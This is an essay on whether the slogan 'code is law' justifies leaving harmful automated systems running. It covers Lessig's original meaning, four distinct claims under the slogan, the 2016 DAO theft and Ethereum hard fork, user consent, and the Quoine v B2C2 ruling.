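# Whether "code is law" can justify leaving harmful automated systems running

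## What people mean by "code is law"

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, made the phrase "code is law" famous with his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He meant that the design of hardware and software determines what people can do online, and so governs them much as legislation does. From about 2016, some users of blockchains, the shared digital records behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, used the phrase for the principle that when an automated system does exactly what its code specifies, the result should stand, even if someone loses a lot of money. Lessig did not argue for that principle, and the people who do often mean different things by it.

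### Lessig's warning

Lessig described four forces that regulate behavior: law, markets, social norms, and architecture, by which he meant the physical or technical makeup of a place or thing. A legislature can restrict smoking and a price rise can discourage it, but a cigarette's smell also matters, since people can smoke a strong-smelling one in fewer places. Online, the architecture is code. One of his examples was America Online, an early internet service whose software prevented ordinary members from addressing more than twenty-three people at once. The company therefore needed no rule against larger meetings, while its owners could write to every member whenever they liked.

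The law professor David Post (2000), in *What Larry Doesn't Get*, called this the "is" of Lessig's book and accepted it, but he disputed the "ought". Lessig wanted politics and collective decisions to shape the code, while Post preferred to let individuals choose among many rival designs. They disagreed about who should write the code, not about whether people must put up with whatever it does.

In *On liberty in cyberspace*, a magazine essay from 2000, Lessig insisted that people write the code and can rewrite it, and that citizens should "interrogate the architecture of cyberspace as we interrogate the code of Congress." He also discussed RealJukebox, a music program that searched its users' hard disks and reported back to the company without telling them. He argued that the law could treat the data as the user's property, so that taking it without permission would be theft.

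In *Code version 2.0*, the second edition of his book, Lessig (2006) conceded the lawyers' complaint that code is not really law. Unlike a legal limit on pollution, which reflects a society's deliberate judgment, a limit in software may not reflect anyone's judgment. He still thought readers would learn something from ignoring this and other differences "for a bit".

None of this concerned blockchains. *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law* (Byrne, 2023), a lawyer's essay on the slogan, points out that Lessig described how code regulates nine years before Bitcoin. Lessig was uneasy about the slogan's later use. In *¿El código sigue siendo ley?* (Dávila, De Filippi and Lessig, 2023), an interview, he recalled feeling a little guilty when he heard defendants in cryptocurrency prosecutions plead that the code had permitted their schemes. His reply to them was that code is law but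 not the only law, and that a securities regulator's prohibition binds them whatever the code allows.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and ways to step in

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep under common rules, with no single operator. Suppose Ana wants to send Ben some ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. She signs the instruction with a secret key. The computers on the network check her signature and balance, and one of them adds the payment to a batch of recent payments, called a block. Each block carries a short digital fingerprint of the block before it. If someone altered an old payment, that block's fingerprint would change, the next block would no longer match it, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. No bank keeps the record, so Ana can't ask one to reverse the payment if she typed the wrong address.

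A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which releases a snack once the buyer has paid and made a selection. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, illustrates the comparison with a toy program that sells cupcakes for 1 ether each. The program checks that the buyer has sent enough ether and that enough cupcakes are in stock, then moves the cupcakes to the buyer's account.

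In the toy program, a buyer who sends 5 ether for one cupcake gets one cupcake and no change. The program also has no instruction for paying out the takings, so a shopkeeper who used it as printed could never withdraw the money. It is a teaching example and shouldn't be used to run a shop, but smart contracts often go wrong in the same way, with every line running as written while the program as a whole does something nobody wanted.

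Such results are hard to undo because the network rejects changes to past entries and, by default, nobody can delete a program once it is on the blockchain. This is usually called immutability, which means that recorded transactions and deployed code cannot ordinarily be changed or undone. People can still intervene in several ways, which differ in what they affect.

Operators can stop many smart-contract systems. *SoK* (2022), a study of attacks on decentralized finance (DeFi, or lending and trading through smart contracts), found that 87 of 183 attacked systems had an emergency pause. It compared this feature to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges. Operators were slow to use it. They paused 51 of the 87 systems within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

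The people who run a blockchain can freeze particular assets and let everything else run. After a theft of about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, Sui's operators froze $162 million of it and later returned that money to the exchange's pool, the news site ForkLog reported.

A deployed program's code stays as it is, but developers can still patch the system. Rickard's *Smart Contract Immutability* describes several ways to do this. One is to have the program take its instructions from a second program, so that developers can later point it to a corrected version. Some systems combine patches with a temporary freeze. Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 2 Emergency Response Procedures*, which governs a network called ZKsync, nine signatories can freeze the system for seven days. Once they have used their freezes, an emergency upgrade must pass before they can order another.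 If the seven days run out, anyone may lift the freeze.

They can also reverse what has happened. BSV Blockchain's *Digital Asset Recovery* sets out a procedure for the network's computers to follow court orders by freezing stolen funds and then reassigning them to the owner. Most networks have no such procedure, so their participants must agree on a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules or records that splits the network unless every participant adopts it. Ethereum's participants did this in 2016 to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, and those who disagreed kept using the old record under the name Ethereum Classic.

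Finally, someone can compensate the victim afterwards, voluntarily or because a court orders it. Unlike the other interventions, this takes a new payment and changes neither the record nor the program, so even a person who objects to all the others can accept it.

Given these options, immutability looks more like a policy that people maintain than a fixed property of the machines. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), an analysis of emergency powers on blockchains, concludes from the 2016 fork that immutability is "ultimately mediated by governance when stakes are high." It also warns that a power to intervene gives attackers and abusers something new to seize.

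### Four claims under one slogan

People who say "code is law" may be making any of four claims.

1. *The descriptive claim:* code controls what people can do. This is Lessig's.
2. *The finality claim:* nobody should undo, inside the system, what the code has executed.
3. *The permission claim:* whatever the code allows a person to do, that person is entitled to do.
4. *The non-intervention claim:* people able to stop or reverse a harmful automated process should not do so.

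A small example shows how these meanings differ. An escrow program holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. A hundred customers of Ben's shop, including Ana, have each locked 10 ether in one. The program cannot check deliveries itself, so a delivery company reports to it on each parcel. The programmer wrote the test backwards, so the program pays Ben when a parcel *fails* to arrive. Ben reads the code, ships nothing, and on Monday collects Ana's 10 ether. The other ninety-nine payments will go out during the week. The developer holds a key that can pause the program.

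Ana can accept the descriptive claim, that the code controlled who got her money, and still reject the finality claim, because she thinks the network should return the money. Her neighbor might accept the finality claim but reject the permission claim. On that view, the record of Monday's payment should stand, but Ben cheated Ana and owes her 10 ether, which he can send her in a new transaction.

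Someone can also accept the permission claim and reject non-intervention. On this view, Ben was clever, broke no rule and may keep what he took, but the developer should pause the program before Tuesday. Legislatures take this approach when they close a tax loophole without pursuing the people who used it. The permission claim is somewhat at odds with non-intervention here, because the pause key is part of the code, and pausing is therefore legitimate if whatever the code allows is legitimate.

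Someone can also oppose intervention without accepting the permission claim. They may think Ben is a thief and still not want the developer to use her key to stop him, because she could use it to stop anyone else too. This position is much harder to dismiss than the permission claim.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, the lawyers Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes argue that blockchain enthusiasts turned the first claim into the third. Lessig's insight was descriptive, they say, but the enthusiasts hardened it into the idea that execution alone creates rights. They think the mistake is to treat the fact that code works as a source of legal authority. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses a similar distinction drawn by the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, who uses the example of golf carts that satellite navigation keeps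 on a set path. Brownsword holds that a golfer learns from the cart's controls what is possible, but not what he ought to do. Mireille Hildebrandt, another theorist, disagrees and treats such constraints as a kind of normativity, but she distinguishes it from the law's, so neither view gives Ben a right to the money.

### The piano and the law of gravity

Arvicco, a supporter of Ethereum Classic, gave one of the clearest statements of the finality claim in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, a post published in September 2016, soon after the fork. He complained that critics took the slogan as support for thieves, and said it meant that on the blockchain "all executions and transactions are final and immutable." He compared this with the law of gravity. If he pushes a piano out of a window, it will fall, but that does not make it legal to push it. If the piano kills a passer-by, telling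 the judge that he had broken no law of physics would be an absurd defence.

So Arvicco accepts that transactions are final but rejects the idea that whatever the code allows is permitted. He writes that disputes about theft and fraud belong to the ordinary legal system. Lessig made a related point about vending machines in a 2018 class that MIT OpenCourseWare recorded. If a customer pays for a soft drink and gets a bottle of gasoline, the machine has completed the transaction, but the seller has still breached an implied promise that the drink was safe.

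The piano seems to me enough to refute the permission claim, because it shows that being able to do something is different from being entitled to do it. It is a weaker argument for finality. Arvicco also says that the Ethereum Foundation, which backed the fork, "broke the 'law'" by imposing an invalid state on the blockchain. Nobody can break the law of gravity, so if people can break the law of the blockchain, it is a rule they ask one another to keep, and they need reasons for keeping it. Ethereum Classic's own record has also been reversed. Myers notes in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that attackers who controlled most of the network's computing power rolled back more than a thousand blocks in one incident, and that Ethereum Classic's developers responded by hiring lawyers.

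Arvicco argues against intervention by asking who would judge which transactions are thefts, what law they would apply, and what right of appeal there would be. He also asks how the community could refuse the next victim after making one exception. He applies these questions to shutting a program down as well as to reversing a payment. He is therefore an example of someone who thinks Ben is a thief but still doesn't want the community to intervene.

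However, his division of labor leaves a gap. A court can order Ben to repay Ana only if somebody can find him, and the order does little good if he has spent the money. The developer with the pause key can act without knowing who Ben is or how much money he has. A pause on Monday afternoon would also help the ninety-nine customers still waiting more than a lawsuit next year.

When an automated system is doing harm exactly as its code specifies, and an identifiable person could stop it, which of the four claims, if any, justifies that person in letting the harm continue? The descriptive claim cannot do so alone, since it describes only what the code makes possible. The finality claim rules out reversing Monday's payment but has no bearing on whether to stop Tuesday's. The permission claim, if true, would clear Ben of wrongdoing, but it would not give the developer a reason not to use her key.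 Only the non-intervention claim would do that, and because that claim is what is in dispute, its defenders need a further argument for it. They might argue that the customers agreed to the code, faults included, that nobody can rely on a rule with exceptions, or that people with the power to stop programs do more damage than the programs they stop. Those arguments would have to work for an escrow program before anyone could extend them to AI agents, which pursue tasks by taking actions themselves.

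## The DAO theft of 2016 and the decision to reverse it

In June 2016 the people who ran Ethereum faced much the same choice as the developer in the escrow example, except that about a seventh of all ether was at stake and nobody held a pause key. The program was The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", an investment fund that existed as a smart contract written by the German startup Slock.it. Investors exchanged ether for tokens, which they used to vote on which projects to fund. The fund had no company or board behind it, only volunteers called curators who vetted the proposals.

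The fund opened on 30 April and took in money for 28 days. DuPont (2017) puts the total at 11,994,260.98 ether, about 14% of all the ether then in existence, from an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people. The ether was worth more than $150 million, a record for crowdfunding at the time.

The fund's website promised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code". Under its terms, which Financial Cryptography's *Ethereum is one step away from creating a workable smart contracting community* (2016) reproduces, investors agreed to whatever the code at a certain blockchain address contained. No explanation, on the website or anywhere else, could add to the code or change it, and the code prevailed over any description that conflicted with it. Financial Cryptography noticed that this arrangement relies on ordinary language more than it seems to, because the code had priority only through a paragraph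 of English that investors accepted by clicking a button. The next section considers whether that click amounted to consent to the loss that followed.

### How a holder of 10 could collect 50

An investor who wanted to leave The DAO had to "split", which meant moving her share into a new fund, called a child DAO, that ran the same code and held the money for 27 days. The program carried out the steps of a split in the wrong order.

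Suppose the fund holds 100 ether and 10 of it belongs to Mara. When she asks to split, the program does four things:

1. It looks up her balance and finds 10.
2. It sends 10 ether to her child fund.
3. It pays any reward due to her account.
4. It sets her balance to 0.

Step 3 can be exploited because an account on Ethereum can itself be a program that runs when it receives a payment. Mara writes hers to request another split each time a payment arrives. The fund hasn't reached step 4, so her balance still reads 10, and another 10 ether goes out. If her program does this until she has made five requests, 50 ether leaves the fund before her balance drops to 0. Moving step 4 ahead of the payments would have prevented this, because her balance would already have been 0 at the second request.

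*Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) explains that a single run of the real attack could multiply a balance only about thirtyfold, because Ethereum limits how many calls a program can stack inside one another. Step 4 should then have wiped the attacker's balance, leaving nothing to split in another run. But just before the program reached that step, the attacker moved the tokens to a second account, so the program wiped an empty balance. The attacker then moved the tokens back and started again.

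In May, before the theft, three researchers had called for a moratorium on The DAO because of other faults in its design. On 9 June a programmer publicly described the repeated-withdrawal bug, and on 12 June Slock.it's Stephan Tual announced that it put no DAO funds at risk. The developers had already written a correction for one of the faulty functions, but Daian found that the corrected version would have been vulnerable to the same attack, because two functions that looked safe separately were unsafe together. Reviewers tend to check functions one at a time, so they can miss this kind of fault.

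On 17 June the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a child DAO. Reports of the stolen ether's dollar value differ, partly because the price of ether fell from $21.50 to $15 as the news spread. At the lower price the loss was about $54 million, but *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) gives a higher figure.

The fund's rules required two weeks of agreement among investors before anyone could change its code, so nobody could patch it in time. Instead, volunteers used the same exploit to drain what was left, originally worth about $100 million, before the attacker or an imitator could. They meant to give it back. Their rescue is a problem for the permission claim, because if the bug gave the attacker a right to a third of the fund, it gave the volunteers an equal right to keep the rest.

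### The letter attributed to the attacker

A day after the theft, an open letter was circulating in the attacker's name. Its author said the withdrawal had used an "intentional feature", quoted the fund's terms, and said a law firm had found that the action complied fully with American law. The author added that a soft or hard fork would be a seizure of "legitimate and rightful ether".

The letter's authorship is doubtful. In *The DAO*, a chapter from a book hostile to cryptocurrencies, Gerard describes it as "purportedly from the attacker" and "probably just trolling". Its argument relies on terms that anyone could have copied from the fund's website. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the attacker believed, but it states the permission claim clearly.

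Some people with no stake in the letter found its reasoning hard to answer. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, a computer scientist's post on Hacking Distributed from the day of the theft, expressed doubt that "hack" was the right word. Calling a program's behavior a bug requires a description of what the program was supposed to do, and The DAO had none apart from its code. On this view, the attacker had understood the code better than the people who wrote it. The post added that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it without a qualm.

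That is a fair criticism of the terms, but it doesn't support the claim by the letter's author that the feature was intentional. The program recorded how much each investor held and set that figure to zero when the investor left, which would be pointless if a holder of 10 was meant to leave with 50. The developers had also been trying to close the hole. But the terms, read literally, made this evidence irrelevant, and the letter's argument depended on that.

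### Three options and 27 days

The attacker could not spend the ether yet because it was in a child fund, where the 27-day wait also applied. During that time, Ethereum's users argued over three options.

The first option was to do nothing. On 28 June, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer, writing on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016), estimated that investors would then lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on how the struggle between the attacker and the volunteers ended. Those in favor of doing nothing thought that badly written contracts had to be allowed to fail, and that a contract the community could undo was no better than a paper one. Some opponents also worried about the attacker's influence over Ethereum, which planned to give people who held more ether more say in confirming transactions. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, recalls a fear of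 leaving about 15% of the supply with a malicious actor. That figure is closer to the whole fund's share of the supply than to the stolen share, since the 3.6 million ether taken was a little over 4% by DuPont's numbers.

The second option was a soft fork, a tightening of a blockchain's rules that miners can enforce by themselves. Miners ran the computers that added new blocks to Ethereum at the time. On the day of the attack, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced a proposal for a soft fork in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). Miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds. This would freeze the ether without reversing any transactions, leaving time to discuss what to do next.

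A week later the developers released software that let miners vote on the freeze. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) describes how the vote would work. Each block has a limit on how much computation it can hold, which miners can raise or lower slightly. Miners who wanted the freeze would lower the limit from 4.7 million units. If it was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days away, every miner with the updated software would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted against it. The freeze would also apply to investors who had split from the fund honestly, and the developers proposed to exempt them later.

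The plan had a serious flaw, which Hess, Keefer and Sirer described two days before the freeze was due to begin. Ethereum charges a fee for every step of computation, even when a transaction fails, so wasting miners' time is normally expensive. Under the soft fork, a miner who came across a forbidden transaction would have to discard it and lose the fee. Anyone could send a program that did a million pointless calculations and touched The DAO only in its last line, and the miner would do all that work for nothing. The sender could even offer an enormous fee to jump the queue, since it would never be collected. Miners couldn't screen out such programs beforehand, because no general method can predict what a program will do without running it. Someone who had bet on a fall in the price of ether could have filled the blockchain with nearly empty blocks at almost no cost. The developers abandoned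 the soft fork.

That left the hard fork, which Hacking Distributed considered technically the cleanest of the three options, though it declined to discuss whether it was right. At block 1,920,000, on 20 July, computers running the new software moved all the ether from more than a hundred listed accounts, including The DAO and its child funds, to a new contract. The contract's main function was to pay 1 ether to anyone who handed in 100 DAO tokens. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) put the amount moved at about 12 million ether. CoinDesk reported that investors had withdrawn roughly 43% of the money within six hours.

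The fork moved ether out of certain accounts at a certain block, although neither the owners' keys nor the programs' instructions had authorized it. *EIP-779*, the technical record of the change, calls this an "irregular state change" (Detrio, 2017). People often say that the fork turned back the clock, but it left intact the rules for processing transactions, a month of other people's payments and the record of the theft itself. It was closer to a court seizing a bank balance than to someone tearing pages out of the bank's books. It still breached the finality claim, since it undid inside the system what the code had done.

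### Who decided

Ethereum had no procedure for deciding whether to reverse the theft through a fork, a change to the network's rules. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016), a developer at the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network, announced one in *To fork or not to fork*. He wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could decide, so a website called Carbonvote would poll the community, counting each ether as one vote. The result would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's program for running an Ethereum computer, would follow the fork by default.

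The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had supported a coin vote in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, warning developers against setting the precedent that they make the hard choices. But the vote was hurried. Kathleen Breitman complained in Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum’s Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year* that it closed in less than 24 hours and that the organizers publicized it only in a blog post and on Twitter and Reddit. Buterin had earlier treated Carbonvote as an informal way to gauge opinion.

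According to OpenSea, holders cast 3.96 million votes for the fork and 0.57 million against, or 87% in favor. If The DAO's 12 million ether was 14% of the supply, the supply was about 86 million, so only around 5% of it was used to vote. Votes were also weighted by coins, so the result reflects how much ether supporters held rather than how many people agreed, and holders with money in The DAO stood to gain if the fork passed.

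One defense of the process is that the vote bound nobody. It set Geth's default, which anyone running the program could override with an option that rejected the fork. Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners followed the fork. That is much better evidence of support than the coin vote, but it is weaker than it looks because it counts operators who updated the software without considering the fork as supporters. The developers were not neutral either, as Fortune (2016) reported that they had lobbied for the fork.

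Gerard writes that several of the Ethereum Foundation's leading figures were curators of The DAO, heavy investors in it, or both, and he treats the fork as large holders bailing themselves out. The curators included Buterin, but also Vlad Zamfir, one of the three researchers who called for a moratorium in May, so not every curator defended the fund. Breitman agreed that there were conflicts of interest, since former Ethereum developers had founded The DAO and several people at the Foundation owned its tokens. She didn't accuse anyone of bad faith, but she objected that the system relied on good faith alone. She proposed a built-in voting system as the remedy, and she was an executive at Tezos, a rival blockchain then in development. Her criticism still holds up, because within about a month the developers had asked miners to vote with a technical setting, then asked coin holders to vote on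 a website, and then left each operator to choose.

The rescue also depended on luck. The 27-day wait was a rule in The DAO's code, but its designers had not written that rule with this theft in mind. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether on the first afternoon, the fork would have had to take it from its buyers. Developers spent weeks on the problem because a seventh of the currency was involved, and it's hard to imagine them doing so for Ana's 10 ether. The case shows that people can intervene in a supposedly unstoppable system and give thousands of investors their money back, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system dependably protects its users.

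### The blockchain that kept the theft

About 15% of miners did not follow the fork at first, and some never did. They kept adding blocks to the original chain, which became Ethereum Classic. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that anyone who had owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned two currencies, ETH on the new chain and ETC on the old one. He said the Foundation would put its resources into ETH.

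The split also caused new losses. Both chains accepted the same signatures, so if Ana paid Ben 5 ETH, Ben could copy her signed instruction to the other chain and collect 5 ETC that she had never meant to send. Programmers call this a replay attack, and the fork included no protection against it. The fork restored the investors' ETH, but the theft stood on the old chain, so the attacker still got ETC. Gerard cites a Reddit discussion from 25 July under a heading that the attacker had withdrawn all the ETC there.

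Supporters of the old chain set out their reasons in Ethereum Classic's Declaration of Independence, modeled on the American one. They accused the Foundation of rushing both forks, making an unofficial poll official a day before deciding, and harming exchanges and thousands of users by leaving out replay protection. They adopted the principle that "code is law", meaning that nobody may reverse or modify transactions "for any reason". They still allowed forks to repair or upgrade the blockchain's own technology, but not to correct for bugs in programs running on it.

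The declaration makes two main arguments. The first is that the record must be immutable, because if the community can change one transaction, it can change any of them, and nobody can rely on the record. A later section examines whether a single exception does that much damage. The second is that every unit of a currency should be worth the same as every other, and the fork made the alleged attacker's ether worth less than everyone else's. Both arguments reflect a worry that Arvicco shared about who would judge, since members of a worldwide community have different laws and customs.

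They do not argue that the attacker deserved the money, and they concede that rescuing The DAO "felt right" at first glance. Their objection extends beyond finality, since they also oppose the soft fork, which would have frozen the ether without reversing anything. Like Arvicco, they oppose intervention, at least through the blockchain's rules, without accepting the permission claim.

The signatories also rely on an early description of Ethereum as a place for programs that run "exactly as programmed", with no chance of fraud, censorship or outside interference. Before The DAO, a reader could take this for a single promise. But if the withdrawal was fraud, the program carried it out by running exactly as written, and only outside interference could put it right. Neither side could keep both promises, so Ethereum's majority gave up the one about interference and the minority gave up the one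 about fraud.

### Ten years later

Both chains survived the split, but the one that reversed the theft became by far the larger. On 24 November 2026, the news site Protos listed ether second among twenty cryptocurrencies, at $1,673, and didn't list ETC. ETH's growth counts against the prediction that reversing one theft would ruin the currency. It doesn't prove that the fork was right, because the Foundation's money and most of the developers went to ETH, which would have helped it whatever users thought about immutability.

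The Foundation still distinguishes between the blockchain and the programs on it. In June 2016 Buterin assured users that Ethereum itself was "perfectly safe". In December 2026 the Foundation gave a similar assurance about the blockchain and ordinary wallets, but warned of a weakness in the cryptography behind privacy programs such as Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). It urged Tornado Cash's users to withdraw their money.

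Some of the rescued ether never returned to its owners. Late investors in The DAO had paid more than the base price of 1 ether per 100 tokens, and the standard refund did not cover the difference. According to Bankless' *TheDAO is Back as a $220M Ethereum Security Fund*, about 70,500 ether from these overpayments was left over, and the curators held about 4,600 more, including tokens that people had sent to the wrong address. The organizers announced in 2016 that anything unclaimed after January 2017 would fund smart contract security, but almost everyone forgot about the plan. DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* credits a pseudonymous researcher with finding the old announcement.

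In January 2026 the people in charge of the money finally acted. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) describes their plan to lock up 69,420 ether, earn an estimated $8 million a year, and spend the earnings on security work. Most of the original ether remains open to claims. The total was worth more than $220 million when they announced the fund, and about $125 million at November's price.

The Security Alliance, whose volunteers respond to thefts as they happen, is one of the groups seeking grants from the fund. Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*, reports that donors had at one point given its three projects $206 toward a goal of $370,000, and that even after a burst of donations none had reached the 25% needed to qualify for the fund's money. The Alliance also runs Safe Harbor, a program that lets developers of a smart-contract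 system authorize rescuers in advance to intervene during an attack. The volunteers who drained The DAO in 2016 using the thief's own method had no such permission and had only promised to give the money back.

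## Whether users consent to everything the code does

Investors in The DAO accepted terms under which the code overrode any description of it. Their acceptance is the starting point for the simplest argument against intervening:

1. Users chose to use a public program.
2. Anyone who chooses a program accepts all its results.
3. A result does not wrong the people who accepted it.
4. So nobody has grounds to intervene.

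This argument rests on the users' agreement, so the code needs no authority of its own. Similarly, a card player who has agreed to the rules can't demand the money back after losing a large bet to an unlikely card. Mitchell, in *The Earl of Ethereum’s Case*, a lawyer's essay from the year of the theft, noted that many of the computers that verified the withdrawals belonged to the people losing money.

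### People who never chose the program

Most of The DAO's investors did choose to take part. But the price of ether fell by about 30% as news of the theft spread, so ether holders who had never invested in the fund also lost money. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that anyone who holds a currency accepts that its price may fall.

The lack of consent is clearer when the money is stolen. Suppose a thief copies Ana's key and puts her ether into a faulty lending program, which pays it out to a stranger. Ana never chose the program, and its users can't give away her money by agreeing among themselves. The *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019), an opinion from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, says that under English law, people who use a blockchain can agree that its record settles who owns what, but that their agreement does not bind outsiders.

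A defender of "code is law" could limit the argument to willing users. But a person with a pause key usually can't tell whose deposits are whose, and a pause stops everyone's payments. Ninety-eight customers who knowingly took a risk cannot consent for a ninety-ninth whose money was deposited by a thief.

### Agreeing to a risk, a procedure or a surprise

Someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts a risk, knowing that she will probably lose and how much. Two companies that send a dispute to an arbitrator accept a procedure, promising to abide by the decision without knowing what it will be. Neither company has agreed to pay if the arbitrator mixes up their names and orders the winner to compensate the loser. Nobody considered that outcome, and their promise assumed that the arbitrator would be deciding their dispute.

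The DAO lost a third of its funds. Investors arguably accepted that risk, since they could have read the public warnings about The DAO's faults. But they could also have read Slock.it's assurance that the repeated-withdrawal bug put no funds at risk.

The consent argument is stronger if it treats the code as a procedure, because the DAO's terms told investors to accept whatever the code did. Few investors could read the code, but that alone doesn't release them, since people are responsible for many contracts they sign without reading. Someone who can't follow a contract can normally pay a lawyer to explain it. The DAO's investors could not have bought a reliable explanation, because the experts who wrote the code misunderstood it and their correction would have failed too. Accepting the terms was more like giving a plumber a signed blank check, which authorizes him to fill in the amount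 of his bill but not to empty the customer's account, even though he could use it to do so.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how far traders had committed themselves to whatever their programs did. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and kept its customers' balances in its own database. It also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell that customers traded against. A program set the prices of these offers based on prices at other exchanges.

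On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made its offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making offers. Quoine got no warning, because its alert for such failures was off. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining offers. Because so few were left, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

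That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software. The software normally calculated its prices from the twenty best offers on the exchange. When there were too few offers, it defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The exchange sold roughly 3,000 of those bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5 bitcoin.

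At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine canceled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five appeal judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. Its terms of use said that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible", and nothing in them exempted Quoine. The company pointed to a risk statement on its website saying it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". But it had posted the statement a month earlier without telling customers that it changed their agreement, so the court held that it was not part of the contract. The court was therefore strict about consent to written terms, although it held traders to prices that no human had approved.

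Quoine's main defense was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and acted unconscionably. No human knew about these trades while the programs were making them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the court considered the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to profit from such a mistake. The court would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

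The evidence favored Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he chose it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister. The majority added that Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than about a term.

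The majority said that the traders had been content to abide by what the algorithms did, at least within their programmed limits, and had not bargained for a right to review the results. It therefore held people to a procedure they had consented to, even though it produced a result they had never contemplated. This supports the idea that choosing a program means accepting its results.

The case is weaker support for "code is law", because the promise Quoine broke was written in English rather than in code. Quoine's own system allowed it to reverse the trades, so if people were entitled to do whatever a system allows, Quoine would have done nothing wrong. The courts did not restore the trades either. The trial judge refused to make Quoine hand over the coins because the price of bitcoin had risen so much that doing so would have caused it substantial hardship. B2C2 was left to seek damages.

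The result also depended on Boonen not knowing that the other side was mistaken. Ben, from the escrow example, read the backwards test and shipped nothing, so he knew his customers were mistaken about when the program would pay him. Under the majority's reasoning, a court could hold that he has no valid contract to rely on. The DAO attacker's case is harder because the fund's terms made the code the entire agreement.

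### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that the contract gave Quoine no right to cancel and that the customers had not mistaken a term in the usual sense. He would still have let the cancellation stand. He thought the majority's test required Boonen to have had "prophetic foresight" when he wrote the program. Mance asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he found the answer in Boonen's email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not submit to every malfunction. He pointed out that a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing without anyone being at fault.

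Mance based his solution on equity, a branch of law that developed to spare people the harsh results of strict rules. Mitchell traces it to the English Court of Chancery, whose orders took priority over those of the ordinary courts after a case in 1615, on the ground that no general law can fit every particular act. Mitchell saw the same problem in the argument over The DAO, and thought that every lasting system of government has needed an "escape valve". Equity suited Mance because a court can refuse to apply it when an innocent buyer would suffer, and nobody had argued that one would in this case.

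The majority argued that the traders could have asked for a right to check their trades and hadn't. Mance replied that the same is true in many cases where courts give relief for mistakes. He seems right, since people who had provided for the mistake wouldn't need the law's help. But the majority's rule is more predictable, which matters to traders. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. A firm that has resold what it received can lose heavily if someone then reverses the original trade.

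### English law on contracts written in code

All five judges applied ordinary contract law to the automated trades, and English law reformers take the same approach. The *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* says that two people can agree to be bound by code "whatever it does", use code merely to carry out an agreement they made elsewhere, or combine the two. A court has to work out from their words and conduct which they intended, because a program can exist without anybody having agreed to it. The statement adds that people who transact with a decentralized organization can be taken to accept its rules, much as members of a club do.

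English law will let people accept whatever a program does if they really mean to, which supports the consent argument. But the statement says people probably don't often agree to a running program alone, because at least one of them would be "contracting blind". It also says courts will intervene in cases of fraud, duress and misrepresentation, and can correct code that doesn't reflect what the parties agreed.

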